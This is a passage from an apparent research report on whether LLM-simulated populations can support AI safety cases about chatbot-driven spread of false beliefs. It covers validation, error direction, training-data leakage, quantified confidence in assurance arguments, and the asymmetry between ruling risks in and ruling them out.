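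Researchers often do not check whether simulated populations vary as much as real ones. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with human data or published findings, and all 14 checked the average. Only nine of the 21 assessed variety, and seven of those found less of it than in human populations. Of the nine studies whose questions depended most on variety, such as those about tipping points, four checked both the average and the variety.

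Variety among people affects how a belief spreads because the people who adopt it are not a random sample. In the running example, suppose each believer tells seven people on average, and each listener has a 10% chance of adopting the belief. If everyone is average, R is 7 × 0.10 = 0.7.

Now suppose that half the population is talkative and receptive. Believers in this half tell ten people, and its members have a 15% chance of adopting the belief when they hear it. Believers in the other half tell four people, and its members have a 5% chance of adopting it. The population averages are still seven people and 10%, but the receptive half supplies three-quarters of the believers, so the average believer tells 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 people. R is therefore 0.85, and if three-quarters of the people the chatbot persuades directly also come from the receptive half, the total is about 667,000.

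If the talkative people are instead the hard ones to persuade, the average believer tells only 5.5 people, R is 0.55 and the total is about 222,000. A simulation of average people would give 333,000 in both cases. To tell which case is closer to reality, the developer would need to know whether the most easily persuaded people also talk the most. A simulated population cannot show this reliably if its members are too similar.

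### From individuals to a population

Accurate individual answers would not guarantee an accurate total, because each round of a simulation starts from the results of the previous one. If simulated people pass a belief on 10% too readily, the first generation of people persuaded by others will be 10% too large, and the eighth will be more than twice its correct size.

Pohl and colleagues identify a related problem they call "simulation drift". Their simulated twins performed best when they started from real opinions, but in a longer simulation only the first round can start that way. Later rounds start from opinions the language model has produced, which become less realistic as its errors accumulate. In many simulations, even the first round does not start from real opinions, because modellers commonly assign the initial opinions at random.

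Taillandier and colleagues call the general problem the "micro-to-macro validity gap". Flaws in individual agents can grow as the agents interact, or make the whole population converge on an artificial consensus. Starting with diverse profiles does not prevent this, since language models may still push different characters towards the same socially acceptable response.

Some social patterns depend more on how people interact than on exactly how each person thinks, so a simulation can also produce a realistic collective outcome from unrealistic individuals. Wu and colleagues cite a language-model version of Schelling's segregation model in which segregated neighbourhoods emerged even though the agents were fairly uniform. They consider this a reason not to dismiss simulations.

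A realistic outcome is weak evidence that a simulation's parts are right. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, point out that several different mechanisms can produce the same collective pattern. For example, a simulation might match the spread of a past rumour because its people are too easily persuaded but talk too little, and the two errors cancel out. They may no longer cancel out if a chatbot gives people more reason to talk.

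Larooij and Törnberg reviewed the research on simulated populations up to March 2025 and were pessimistic. In many studies, researchers checked only whether the simulated behaviour seemed believable. Even the most rigorous studies did not adequately show operational validity, the reviewers' term for output that is accurate enough for its intended purpose. They expect language models to make the old problems of agent-based models worse, because nobody can fully explain why a language model made a character change its mind, whereas a modeller can inspect a rule that gives someone a 2% chance of adopting a belief.

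Wu and colleagues are less pessimistic but would limit what researchers claim. If a simulation matches the real population's averages but has too little variety, they advise making only qualitative claims about the population. If the averages are wrong as well, the simulation may be unusable. In 18 of the 21 studies they reviewed, researchers already limited their claims to qualitative collective patterns.

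In the running example, a qualitative claim might be that the belief spreads faster when users can forward the chatbot's answers. Taillandier and colleagues would want this pattern to hold when the random numbers, the wording of the prompts and the language model change, and to be falsifiable with data. "Fewer than 600,000" is a quantitative claim, so under either group's advice a developer could not base it on a simulated population that has passed only these checks.

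Simulations can still be useful within such limits. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes more than a year of work with a university's emergency team, which led to a simulation of a graduation ceremony with 13,000 agents. The team used the simulation to improve volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, not to forecast what would happen in an emergency. Li and colleagues recommend starting with scenarios that people can check against reality, such as a crowd leaving a stadium, which the team can compare with a real crowd.

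### Which way the errors push

A developer could tolerate a large error if it always made the spread estimate too high. But some known distortions raise the estimate and others lower it, and nobody appears to have measured how much each one changes it.

| Distortion | Likely effect on the spread estimate |
|---|---|
| Simulated people drift towards accurate beliefs | Too low for a false belief |
| Nobody deliberately promotes the belief | Too low |
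| Nobody corrects or removes the belief | Too high |
| Simulated people give in too easily | Too high |
| Simulated people conform too much | Too low while the belief is rare, too high once it is common |
| Emotional appeals have too little effect | Too low for a frightening belief |
| Too little variety | Unknown |
| Opinions change too often but by too little | Unknown |

Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a bias towards accuracy drove groups of language models to a consensus. For example, a character might reject a well-known conspiracy theory because the model has learned that it is false, even if the character's profile describes someone who would believe it. This distortion would be weaker for a new rumour about a local politician, which the model could not recognise as false. A developer that tested its simulator only on well-known falsehoods could therefore underestimate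 how far they spread and learn little about new ones.

A simulation of only ordinary users leaves out adversaries, such as a political campaign that might notice the chatbot's falsehood and pay to promote it. Anyone persuaded as a result would count towards the developer's total. The simulation also leaves out journalists, fact-checkers and moderators, who would slow the falsehood's spread. Adding only the adversaries, or only the people who counter them, would bias the estimate.

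Wu and colleagues mention a simulation in which the agents conformed more than people do. How this affects the estimated spread of a belief depends on how common the belief is. While few agents hold it, the others conform to the majority who reject it, which lowers the estimate. If most of an agent's friends come to hold it, the agent adopts it too readily. A simulation could therefore underestimate the chance that a belief starts to spread widely and overestimate how far it spreads if it does.

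Chen and colleagues found that language models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A simulation would therefore underestimate how persuasive a frightening story is and overestimate how persuasive a false claim attributed to a professor is. A developer would have to know what kind of falsehood to expect before it could tell whether its estimate was too low or too high.

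The direction of the error is also unknown when simulated opinions change too often but by too little, a pattern Pohl and colleagues observed. Suppose that 100 real people hear an argument, and ten of them move two points on a five-point scale and the rest do not move. In the simulation, 22 people move one point. If a one-point move counts as adopting the belief, the simulation gives 22 believers instead of ten, but if adoption requires two points, it gives none. The error can change again in later rounds, when several small changes to the same simulated person's opinion may add up to enough to count as adoption.

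A modeller can correct some of these distortions by adding campaigners and fact-checkers to the simulation or starting from surveyed opinions. Others come from the language model, and correcting them requires human data on the same process. Without such data, a developer has no reason to assume that the errors cancel out or that the estimate overstates the risk.

### When the outcome is already in the training data

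A developer can measure the overall error by simulating a belief that has already spread and comparing the result with what happened, but this test can be misleading if the language model's training data describes the outcome. For example, if a developer simulates the spread of the 2020 rumour that 5G phone masts cause COVID-19, the training data probably includes many articles about who believed the rumour and how it spread. If the simulated total is close to the real one, the model may be reproducing those articles rather than simulating how people influence each other.

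Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models can replay historical events from their training data. Changing the names and dates does not reliably prevent this, because a model may still infer which event the scenario describes, as Wu and colleagues note. Leakage could even make the simulation less accurate. If the model has learned that fact-checkers debunked the rumour, the simulated people may reject it sooner than real people did in 2020.

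Leakage of test data into training usually makes a simulator look more accurate than it is, so poor results are easier to trust than good ones. The ChangeMyView posts came from a dataset published in 2016, so the eight language models may have been trained on some of them, including the record of which replies changed the poster's mind. Even so, the models' judgments agreed only slightly with the posters'.

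Even if the developer used events from after the model's training, it would have to stop the model from searching the web and make sure nobody had since updated it with newer text. The developer would also know the outcome while building the simulation and could adjust the settings until the results matched it.

### A forecast recorded before release

Recording the forecast before the event would be a more convincing test. There appears to be no published example of this for beliefs spread by an AI system, but a developer could do it during a staged release. The developer would fix the simulation's language model, prompts, friendship network and settings, and record the forecast where nobody could alter it. It would then release the chatbot in some regions and compare the forecast with surveys.

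This kind of test is difficult because, as Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, nobody can observe the same country both with and without the chatbot. Releasing the chatbot in some regions before others partly solves this problem. For example, a random draw could decide which ten of 20 similar regions get the chatbot first. The other ten would show roughly what would have happened without it, unless many people talk to friends in another region.

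The test also needs simple forecasts to compare with the simulator's. If the chatbot directly persuades 1% of each region's inhabitants, as in the running example, a simulator with R = 0.7 would forecast that about 1.5% acquire the belief from other people within three rounds. Taking R = 0.5 from the Austrian study of licence fees would give about 0.9% without a simulation. The simulator's forecast would be the more accurate of the two if the surveys found 1.4%, but the less accurate if they found 1%.

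One accurate forecast could be luck, so the developer should record forecasts for many beliefs, including some that it expects to die out. Each forecast should include a range as well as a single number. If the developer gives 90% ranges for 20 beliefs, about 18 of the outcomes should fall inside them. If only 11 do, the simulator's ranges are too narrow, even if some of its central forecasts were nearly right.

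For ethical reasons, the test would have to use ordinary beliefs that the chatbot was likely to influence anyway, such as opinions on a local transport plan. The developer would still need to explain why the scores were relevant to a harmful falsehood.

Someone other than the developer should run the test. Luo and colleagues argue that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the result. Their argument is about government policy, but it also applies to an AI developer with a product to release, who could test only beliefs that are easy to forecast. An independent body should therefore choose the beliefs, hold the recorded forecasts, commission the surveys and publish the scores whatever they are.

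Luo and colleagues also want an official record of who chose the scenarios, who validated the simulation and what it cannot capture. They worry especially about marginalised groups, whom language models tend to stereotype and for whom historical data may reflect past discrimination. If the people running the simulation cannot validate it for such a group with that group's participation, Luo and colleagues would limit its use to other populations and state that limit prominently. In the running example, a developer that had not validated its simulator for recent immigrants could not use it to support a claim about all 10 million inhabitants.

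A simulator that passed these tests would itself be a risk because, as Luo and colleagues point out, an accurate model of how a population behaves could help someone manipulate it. A propagandist could use a good spread simulator to find the message and the first audience that would produce the most believers. The developer would therefore have good reason not to publish the simulator, but the independent body would still need full access to it.

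## How much confidence a simulated spread estimate can carry

The developer in the running example has a simulated total of 333,000 and some idea of how its simulator can go wrong. Before approving the release, reviewers will want to know how sure they can be that the true total will stay under 600,000. The developer can answer with a probability, but a safety case can contain two kinds of probability that are easy to confuse.

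### Probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

A claim can include a probability, such as "there is at most a 5% chance that more than 600,000 extra adults will adopt the belief". Confidence is the degree of belief that the whole claim is true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the next one. That 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is and is based on a track record, which no spread simulator has.

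A developer can often gain confidence by weakening the claim. It might be 70% confident that the total will stay under 600,000, but 85% confident that the chance of exceeding 600,000 is at most 20%. Rewording the claim doesn't make the chatbot safer, and someone still has to decide whether a 20% chance is acceptable.

The scatter across simulation runs measures neither kind of probability. Suppose the developer runs a simple simulation 1,000 times with R = 0.7, and chance alone determines how many people each believer persuades. About 95% of the runs will give a total within roughly 3,200 of 333,000, and none will come near 600,000. Because every run used R = 0.7, the developer can't conclude from them that the chance of exceeding the limit is practically zero. If the true R is 0.85, the true total is about 667,000, but the runs will still cluster around 333,000.

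The developer could instead draw a different R for each run. If it draws R uniformly from 0.5 to 0.85, about 5% of the runs exceed the limit, and it can put that figure in the claim. If it extends the range to 0.9, the figure rises to 17%, so confidence in the 5% depends on the reasons for stopping at 0.85. It also depends on everything the runs share, such as the friendship network.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in our knowledge of it. They suggest that a developer could include aleatoric uncertainty in the claim itself and let epistemic uncertainty determine how confident to be in that claim. For persuasion, nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic, because the effects of chance average out across 100,000 initial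 believers while the uncertainty about R remains.

### What Assurance 2.0 asks for before any number

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases. Their 2022 paper, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argues that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. They want assessors to check that the argument is sound, look for defeaters and examine the doubts that remain. They aim for "indefeasible" justification, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

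An argument is sound if its conclusions follow from its premises and the evidence for each premise is strong enough. To judge the strength of evidence, an assessor has to compare their confidence in a claim before and after seeing the evidence. Suppose a reviewer was already 85% confident that the belief would not reach 600,000 people, because most rumours die out, and the simulation raises this to 87%. The reviewer's final confidence is high, but the simulation added only two percentage points.

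As Barrett and colleagues explain, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it in the case. Any probability attached to those claims is meaningless. In the running example, one such defeater is that nobody has measured onward transmission for beliefs from a chatbot. Until the developer answers it, under Assurance 2.0 the developer can't assign a confidence figure to the claim of fewer than 600,000, however carefully it has estimated the rest.

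A developer may leave some doubts unresolved if they pose little risk, judged by how likely they are to matter and how bad the result would be. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a doubt that is negligible even when it occurs many times, or a limited number of minor doubts whose combined risk is small. A slightly ambiguous survey question might qualify, but doubt about R does not, because raising R from 0.7 to 0.9 triples the total.

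In their cyber example, Barrett and colleagues found that the developer has to assess the risk from a residual doubt, but nobody knows what to assess if the doubt concerns attacks of an unknown kind. Persuasion raises a similar problem. To show that an error in the simulation would do little harm, the developer needs an independent idea of how far the belief could spread, but it built the simulation because it had no such idea.

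### From five sub-claims to one figure

A developer who has answered every defeater may want to express confidence in the whole argument as a number. Assurance 2.0 originally offered two ways to calculate this from confidence in the argument's parts. The product method multiplies the confidences and is exact if the parts are independent. The sum of doubts method adds up the doubts about each part and subtracts the total from one, where doubt is one minus confidence. This gives a lower bound however the parts depend on each other.

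Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a fragment of the cyber safety case. The fragment's main claim is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. It has seven parts that need a probability: three steps (detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the system down), a side-claim for each step, and a side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay. With illustrative values between 0.6 and 0.9, the product method gave a confidence of about 20%, and the sum of doubts gave zero. They then worked out what equal confidence p in each part would bring the whole to 95%:

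- Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993
- Sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

So a modest target for a small fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach this level when the parts are judgements about the future, and they note that a full safety case would require even more. It is also unclear whether 95% would be enough, because frontier AI has no standards like those in aviation and car-making that set how much rigour each level of risk requires.

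The claim of fewer than 600,000 rests on the five sub-claims about direct effect, reach, onward transmission, model structure and coverage of scenarios. If the developer is 90% confident in each, the results are:

- Product: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%
- Sum of doubts: 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 50%

The developer would need about 99% confidence in each of the five sub-claims to reach 95% overall. Even 90% is generous for onward transmission, where the developer has little human data. If confidence in that sub-claim is 60% and the others stay at 90%, overall confidence is 39% if the sub-claims are independent, and could be as low as 20% if they are not.

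A result of 59% is the confidence that all five sub-claims are true. It does not imply a 41% chance that the total exceeds 600,000, because the main claim can be true even if one sub-claim is false. If R turns out to be 0.8, for example, the sub-claim that R is at most 0.7 is false, but the total is 500,000, which is still within the limit. The developer should therefore make each sub-claim no stronger than the main claim requires. If it claims only that R is at most 0.8, and this raises its confidence in that sub-claim from 90% to 95%, the product rises to 62%.

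Bloomfield and Rushby have since changed their advice. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because both give very low figures for large arguments and largely ignore how the argument fits together. They now choose a rule according to how the sub-claims support the main claim. The choice matters a great deal, as five confidences of 90% show:

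| Rule | When it fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All the sub-claims are needed, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | At least 50% |
| Product | All are needed, and they are independent or each figure assumes that the earlier sub-claims are true | 59% |
| Weighted average | Each sub-claim covers a separate part of the risk | 90% |
| Largest single confidence | The sub-claims address the same doubts and overlap completely | 90% |
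| Product of doubts | Each sub-claim supports the main claim by an independent route | 99.999% |

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) draws a similar distinction between alternative arguments, where either of two items can support a claim, and complementary ones, where the claim needs both.

The spread calculation is complementary, because a precise figure for reach doesn't help if R is 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the cyber fragment of Barrett and colleagues as a chain, in which each step depends on the success of the previous one, and found that multiplying the confidences was the correct rule for it. Multiplying also seems right for the spread calculation, provided the developer estimates its confidence in each sub-claim assuming the earlier ones are true. Averaging the developer's five confidences would give 90%, but it would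 treat an error about R as if it affected only one-fifth of the total.

### The case against the figures

Many safety engineers distrust attempts to quantify confidence. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for doing so and concluded in 2017 that they needed further validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of several methods, mostly without success, and found some of the results implausible. They also found that the methods' inventors usually illustrated them with examples rather than testing them in experiments or against the history of real systems.

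Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases. The most common ways of gaining confidence were review by colleagues, searching for defeaters and comparison with checklists. Barrett and colleagues count 13 of the 19 as having a negative view of quantitative methods and one as having a positive view. Some interviewees doubted that anyone could reduce a body of qualitative evidence to a single reliable number. Diemert and colleagues drew the sample from their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

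Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. They check the logic separately before calculating anything, so they don't need the numbers to tell whether the argument makes sense. This answers the charge of implausible results better than it answers the demand for validation, since nobody seems to have compared the method's figures with how often such claims turn out to be true.

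Barrett and colleagues use the method but also have objections to it. One is that the product and the sum of doubts both penalise thoroughness. Suppose the developer splits onward transmission into "believers raise the subject no more often than assumed" and "their friends agree no more often than assumed", and is 90% confident in each. The case now has six sub-claims and the product falls from 59% to 53%, though the chatbot has not changed and reviewers can see the reasoning more clearly. Assurance 2.0 let assessors adjust the figure by hand to compensate, but this makes the result more subjective.

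Stating confidence only in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather but managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look too small. Members of a developer's board could likewise interpret "reasonable confidence" in different ways, or rely on a figure such as "59% confidence" that makes the risk look too small.

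Barrett and colleagues, like Bloomfield and Rushby, would use the figures mainly for comparisons. This seems right for a spread estimate. The developer can use the figures to show which sub-claim weakens its safety case most, but it cannot defend 59% as a fact about the case.

### Listing and eliminating doubts

The main alternative is eliminative argumentation, which Diemert and colleagues describe. In this method, confidence grows as the developer identifies reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and resolves them. A developer that has resolved 18 of 20 defeaters can report the result as "18 out of 20", but this does not mean the claim has a 90% probability of being true. The two open defeaters might be that nobody has measured onward transmission and that beliefs may spread faster once they are common, and either alone could make the claim false. The list of open defeaters is therefore much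 more informative than the count.

Researchers disagree about how much confidence a developer gains by resolving a defeater. Suppose someone objects that users might forward screenshots of the chatbot's answers, and the developer finds that they almost never do. On one view, this only restores the confidence we had in the safety case before the objection. On the other, we should now be more confident than we were before, because the claim has withstood a challenge. The second view is more convincing if the people who raised the objections were trying hard to refute the claim, because a developer can always invent weak objections and answer them.

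For this reason, Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to take part in the search. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm if a prosecutor argues the other side. In one case they cite, external reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident. One of the people involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

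They also propose a score for deciding which defeater to investigate first. The developer adds the probability that the defeater is right to the gain in overall confidence if it is wrong, then divides by the effort of investigating it. In their example, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65 but the gains are only 0.08 and 0.03, so the gains barely affect the scores. A developer using equal weights could end up investigating defeaters that are probably right but matter little to overall confidence, so for a spread estimate it should give the gain much more weight.

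### Language models as the experts

Whichever method the developer uses, someone has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate a panel of 50, each with a role such as economist or policy analyst. Each simulated expert gave a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and tried again. This continued until the panel roughly agreed, for at most five rounds. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers changed least.

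The researchers tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were closer to how often the events happened than the site's own forecasts were. The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber template. It rated seven of them between 62% and 73% likely to be right, and ten repetitions gave similar answers.

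Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because outsiders can repeat the procedure and check it. But like low scatter across simulation runs, it shows only that the procedure is stable. Fifty copies of one model may agree because they share the same mistake. The panel also differed most from Metaculus on questions that often involved complex social and political developments, and the spread of a false belief is one such development. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from language models.

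Checking a simulated population with a panel built from the same language model would also make the argument circular, because the same error could affect both. Suppose the model underestimates how often people repeat what a chatbot has told them. The simulated people will then repeat it too rarely, which makes R too low. If the developer asks the panel whether an R of at most 0.7 is realistic, the panel may answer "90% likely" because of the same underestimate.

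Using another company's model for the panel would help only a little, because language models' judgments about persuasion tend to be closer to each other's than to people's. Barrett and colleagues include circularity in their checklist of defeaters. Their example is a test of an AI system's abilities whose designers assumed the system lacked those abilities. People could still use a panel to find possible defeaters to investigate.

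### When a second line of evidence helps

A developer may hope to gain confidence in a claim by supporting it in two ways. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the effect with a software example. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and an independent analysis gives 90%, multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves a doubt of 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% confident that the two methods are independent and sufficient, the combined confidence falls to about 89.5%, which is lower than for testing alone.

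Suppose a study of real people gives the developer 80% confidence that R is at most 0.7, and a simulation gives 70%. If the two are independent, the combined doubt is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and confidence rises to 94%. But suppose the developer calibrated the simulation on the study by adjusting the simulated people until they passed the belief on as often as the participants did. The simulation then contains any error in the study, such as participants keeping quiet about the chatbot because they knew researchers were watching. If the simulation adds no further evidence, confidence stays at 80%.

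Partial overlap gives a result in between. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the participants were atypical in a way that misleads both the study and the simulation, and the remaining doubts are independent. Confidence is then about 84%. The simulation adds four percentage points, compared with the 14 it would add if it were fully independent of the study.

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) treat two sources as independent only if they draw on separate bodies of information, and they use different formulas for independent and dependent sources. They also keep uncertainty separate from disbelief, so a developer with no evidence gets a different result from one with strong evidence on both sides. With r observations for a claim and s against it, the usual formula gives an uncertainty of 2/(r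 + s + 2).

Eight favourable observations and two unfavourable ones therefore leave an uncertainty of 17%. If the developer counted a simulation fitted to those ten observations as ten more, the uncertainty would appear to fall to 9%, although nobody had observed anything new.

Barrett and colleagues give a rule, taken from Assurance 2.0, for how much a second item of evidence adds. Confidence in the claim rises by the factor

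P(second item | claim is true, first item) / P(second item | first item)

A second piece of evidence raises confidence in a claim most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone but expected if the claim is also true. A simulation calibrated to a study's R is almost certain to reproduce that R, with or without the assumption that the claim is true, so the match hardly changes confidence in the claim.

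The same simulation can provide more support for the claim if the developer tests another of its predictions. Suppose the developer is 75% confident in the claim, and the simulation forecasts how the belief will spread in a region the study did not cover. The developer thinks a survey there has a 60% chance of matching the forecast if the claim is true, and a 50% chance overall. Because the survey could contradict the forecast, a match raises the developer's confidence by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, to 90%.

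### What would raise confidence most

Suppose the developer is 60% confident in the sub-claim about onward transmission and 90% confident in each of the other four, which gives a product of 39%. Perfect figures for reach would raise the product to 44%, while a study that raised confidence in the onward transmission sub-claim to 90% would raise it to 59%. Even if the developer knew R exactly, the product would be only 66%, because the other four sub-claims would still be uncertain.

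To be much more confident, the developer would have to replace part of the calculation with observed data. With surveys from a staged release in one region, the argument could rest on three sub-claims: the surveys count the extra believers correctly, the rest of the country resembles the region, and the belief will not spread faster later. If the developer has 90% confidence in each sub-claim, multiplying the three gives about 73% confidence in the whole argument.

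Part of that gain is an artefact, because the arithmetic gives a higher figure for any argument with fewer steps. The rest is real, because a survey counts believers however they came to believe, so errors in the simulated friendship network or retelling rules cannot distort the count. The sub-claim about later spread would probably be the weakest of the three, because the surveys could not yet have observed that spread. A simulation could help support this sub-claim, particularly if it had already forecast the results in the region correctly.

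## Ruling a risk in and ruling it out

To rule a risk in is to give sufficient reason to treat it as real. To rule it out is to give sufficient reason to treat it as absent or below the threshold. The developer in the running example is trying to rule a risk out, since it claims that the chatbot will produce fewer than 600,000 extra believers. But simulation may be better suited to ruling risks in. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

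1. To show that a risk exists, someone needs only one credible path to harm.
2. To exclude the risk, the developer needs every relevant path to fall short of harm.
3. A simulation covers only the paths that its builder imagined.
4. So a simulation is better at showing that a risk exists than that it does not.

Suppose the developer simulates four ways for the belief to spread: conversation, screenshots, group chats and local news. If one of them credibly leads to a million believers, that is enough to rule the risk in, regardless of the other three. If all four stay under 600,000, the risk still isn't ruled out, because the belief could spread in a fifth way, such as a television presenter reading out the chatbot's answer.

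### The same argument about capability evaluations

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, similarly argue that evaluations establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might still succeed with more training, better tools or different instructions. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the model's best performance.

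The main example comes from computer security. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory error. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A safety case that relied on the first result would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception. If evaluators are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses and still find none, the developer can assume that attackers will find none either. Evaluators might have this advantage if they alone can use a version of the model without safety training, or retrain it for the dangerous task. They lose it if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, and they may never have it over a well-resourced state. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of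 this standard.

Only half of their argument carries over to simulated societies. A low estimate of how far a belief spreads doesn't set an upper bound on the risk, just as a failed capability test doesn't set one on capability. But a high estimate doesn't set a lower bound either. A model that exploits a memory error in a test has actually exploited it, but no real person has come to believe anything when a belief reaches a million simulated people. A high estimate is therefore only as credible as the simulation's inputs and rules.

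The exception is also less useful for persuasion because falsehoods can spread without anyone planning it, even if evaluators are better than any propagandist at finding ways to spread them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) similarly notes that some risks depend on how a system interacts with a complex world, and that society may turn out to be less resilient than expected.

Goemans and colleagues offer a way to avoid checking every path. In their cyber template, the developer tests at least the attacks that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the model can't help with these, it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. A developer could similarly simulate the falsehoods that spread most readily, and argue that if those stop spreading, the rest will too.

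That argument needs a reliable ranking of falsehoods, and the chatbot could change the ranking. A false claim about pension rules might normally be too dull to repeat, but users might repeat it if a chatbot told each of them how much money they were about to lose. In their own field, Goemans and colleagues leave open how a developer can know that it has identified every relevant way to cause harm. They consider this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

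### When an alarm is credible

The first premise makes ruling a risk in sound easy, and with a flexible enough model it is too easy. In the running example, anyone can get any total they like by setting R = 1 − 100,000/total. With R = 0.98, for example, half the country ends up believing the falsehood. They could get a similar result from a simulated population by describing the artificial people as gossips who trust everything they read. Neither result would be a reason to delay the chatbot, because the assumptions were chosen to produce it.

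The word "credible" in the first premise therefore matters a great deal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for assessing reactor risk, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), defines a credible outcome as one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis. For persuasion, that basis might be a survey showing that people often forward a chatbot's answers to group chats.

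The inputs also have to be credible together. Suppose a critic of the developer picks high values for how often believers raise the subject, how many friends they tell and how many of those friends agree. If each true value has a one in ten chance of being at least that high, and the three are independent, the chance that all three are that high is one in a thousand. Experts might therefore be right to reject the scenario even if they accept each input on its own.

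A credible scenario shows that harm is possible, but not that it is likely. Suppose the simulation gives R = 0.9 if half of the chatbot's users share its answers as screenshots, and experts agree that half of them could. The developer now knows one way the total could reach a million, but the simulation doesn't estimate how likely it is that half of the users will share answers. A pilot release might show that 2% do.

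If harm is possible, the developer should investigate and perhaps take easy precautions, such as removing the button that shares an answer, but if harm is likely, it should withhold the chatbot or change it substantially. A simulation alone can often justify the first response, but the second usually requires data about real people, so ruling a risk in is harder than the first premise suggests.

### How the direction of error matters

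The argument's conclusion also needs testing. Medicine has well-developed measures of how well a test rules a condition in or out. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) discusses a rule many clinicians learn, that a positive result on a specific test rules the condition in and a negative result on a sensitive test rules it out.

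The same measures apply to a simulator. Suppose 10% of chatbots are dangerous, meaning that they would lead to at least 600,000 extra believers. The simulator flags a chatbot if the simulated total reaches that number. A selective simulator flags 60% of the dangerous chatbots and 10% of the safe ones. A cautious simulator, which uses the high end of the plausible range for each input, flags 99% of the dangerous chatbots and 50% of the safe ones. For 1,000 chatbots, the results are:

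| | Selective simulator | Cautious simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of 100 dangerous chatbots | 60 | 99 |
| Flagged, out of 900 safe chatbots | 90 | 450 |
| Chance that a flagged chatbot is dangerous | 40% | 18% |
| Chance that an unflagged chatbot is dangerous | 4.7% | 0.2% |

The selective simulator fits the asymmetry argument. A flag raises the risk from 10% to 40%, while the absence of a flag only about halves it. The cautious simulator shows the opposite asymmetry, since a flag less than doubles the risk but the absence of one cuts it by a factor of about 45. So the three premises alone don't establish the conclusion, which also depends on whether the simulator tends to miss dangerous chatbots or to flag safe ones.

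Likelihood ratios express this without assuming that 10% of chatbots are dangerous:

- Positive ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
- Negative ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

The odds of danger after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the relevant ratio. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of statistical control charts, treats a positive ratio above 10 as strong evidence for a condition and a negative ratio below 0.1 as strong evidence against it. The selective simulator has ratios of 6 and 0.44, so neither of its results is strong evidence. The cautious simulator has ratios of 1.98 and 0.02, so a negative result is strong evidence for ruling a risk out, but a positive result is very weak evidence for ruling one in.

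High sensitivity alone isn't enough to rule a risk out. A simulator that flags 99% of dangerous chatbots and 99% of safe ones is as sensitive as the cautious simulator, but its negative ratio is 1. The rare chatbot it doesn't flag is therefore as likely to be dangerous as any other. Baeyens and colleagues object to the clinicians' rule partly because sensitivity and specificity describe how likely a test result is when the patient's condition is already known, while a clinician has to judge from the result how likely the condition is.

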